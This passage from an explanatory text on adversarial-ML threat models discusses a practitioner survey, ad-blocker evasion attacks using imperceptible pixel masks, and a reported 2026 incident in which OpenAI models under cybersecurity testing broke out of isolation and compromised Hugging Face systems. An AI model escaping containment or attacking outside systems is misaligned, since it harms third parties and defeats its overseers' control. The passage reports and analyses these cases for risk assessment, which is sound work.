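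Participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders significantly less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on other factors, such as the business model or the industry. If so, access could widen without anyone considering the security risk.

The survey relies on what practitioners know about their own systems, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher. For example, a stolen copy of a model would give an attacker white-box access that no participant had reported. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Their figures are therefore of little use for assessing public chatbots, which anyone can query, or open-weight language models.

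### Advertisers and ad blockers

Advertisers trying to evade ad blockers, programs that hide advertisements on web pages, have changed their method of attack after each new defence. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) traces the stages of this contest. Early blockers identified ads using lists of web addresses and fragments of page code. Publishers and advertising networks responded by changing the code.

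The ad blocker uBlock searched Facebook for the caption "Sponsored", which marks paid posts. Facebook kept the caption visible to readers but scrambled the code that displayed it. It also hid false "Sponsored" captions in ordinary posts, so that a blocker that relied on them would remove posts its users wanted to see.

The next defence was to ignore the code and detect ads by how they look to a person. Adblock Plus, another blocker, announced a neural network that would find ads in screenshots. To test how advertisers might respond, Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers, some taken from existing blockers and others modelled on them. They evaded all seven with changes that readers would not notice.

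One of the seven ad detectors compares a coarse summary of each image with known advertising logos. It withstood small pixel changes, but the researchers defeated it by adding up to three transparent rows or columns to the logo. They also attacked a classifier that examined whole pages, which they had built to imitate the Adblock Plus network because that network had not been released. They used 200 screenshots of news sites to build a 99% transparent mask that covered the page. The mask hid every ad in 20 new screenshots from the classifier.

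Facebook scrambled its code in practice, but the attacks on the visual classifiers were the researchers' own. So when Kang and colleagues later explained unforeseen attacks with the example of advertisers altering the pixels of their ads, they were making a reasonable prediction rather than describing a recorded case.

Gilmer and colleagues had doubted that real attackers limit themselves to small pixel changes, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that this threat model fits visual ad blocking. Publishers have a reason to keep changes small because they want their pages to look the same to readers, and they have white-box access to the blocker's classifier because it runs on users' own computers. However, the fit depends on the defence. Resistance to pixel changes became essential once blockers relied on the picture, but it would not have helped a blocker that advertisers could defeat by rewriting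 page code.

Tramèr and colleagues also showed that an ordinary Facebook user could exploit a blocker's visual classifier by uploading an altered image that made the blocker hide another person's post. A threat model that covered only publishers, advertising networks and advertisers would have left out this attacker, who has no ads to protect.

### When the system under test is the attacker

A threat model can also leave out the system being tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

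A test score describes a system under assumptions about its surroundings, and these can fail even if the system behaves exactly as it did in the test. Let $F$ be a harmful failure and $I$ the event that the isolation holds. Then

$$\Pr(F)\leq\Pr(F\mid I)+\Pr(\text{not }I)$$

Suppose tests put the chance of harm at one in a million per run while the isolation holds, and the isolation fails in one run in 1,000. The total risk per run is then at most about one in 1,000. More tests inside the isolated environment can lower the estimated chance of harm while the isolation holds, but not the estimated chance that it fails. That requires testing the isolation itself against the models it has to contain.

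The safeguards around a model can also be stronger in normal use than in a test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If this is right, the incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI's products than about its testing. But this is the company's own judgement, made after the event. Models under test can also harm outsiders before any product is released.

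### What the records leave out

An attack appears in the records only if somebody tries it, it succeeds, the victim notices and the victim reports it. If attackers make $n$ attempts, a share $p$ succeeds, victims notice a share $d$ of the successes and report a share $r$ of those they notice, then the expected number of reports is

$$n\times p\times d\times r$$

A tester can't work out $p$, the probability that an attack succeeds, from the number of reports alone. Five reports could come from 10,000 attempts with a 50% success rate if victims notice and report only one success in 1,000. They could also come from 100 attempts with a 5% success rate if victims notice and report every success. Even a weak system will have no reports if nobody attacks it.

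Little is known about $d$. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, from 1 to 100, but the answers centred on 50 and varied too widely for the researchers to use. Even developers who monitor their own systems can overlook failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

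Investigations after an incident are also limited by the period they cover. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to analyse the breach independently. The analysis was to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An analysis of one week can explain that week's events in detail, but it can't establish how often similar failures happened earlier.

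The two AI Incident Database searches are especially weak evidence that attacks are rare. A victim may not know that an attacker caused the error, and the searches would miss a report that described the event in different terms. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, few outsiders had the access that many published attacks require, which could also help explain the low count.

Even complete records would mostly show the cheapest methods that still worked. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that building a tool to produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace costs more than computing an adversarial example. A phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to pay for such a tool. If the company behind the detector trains it to recognise blurred and cropped logos, phishers will have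 to try something else, and the counts from July 2022 don't show how much harder that will be.
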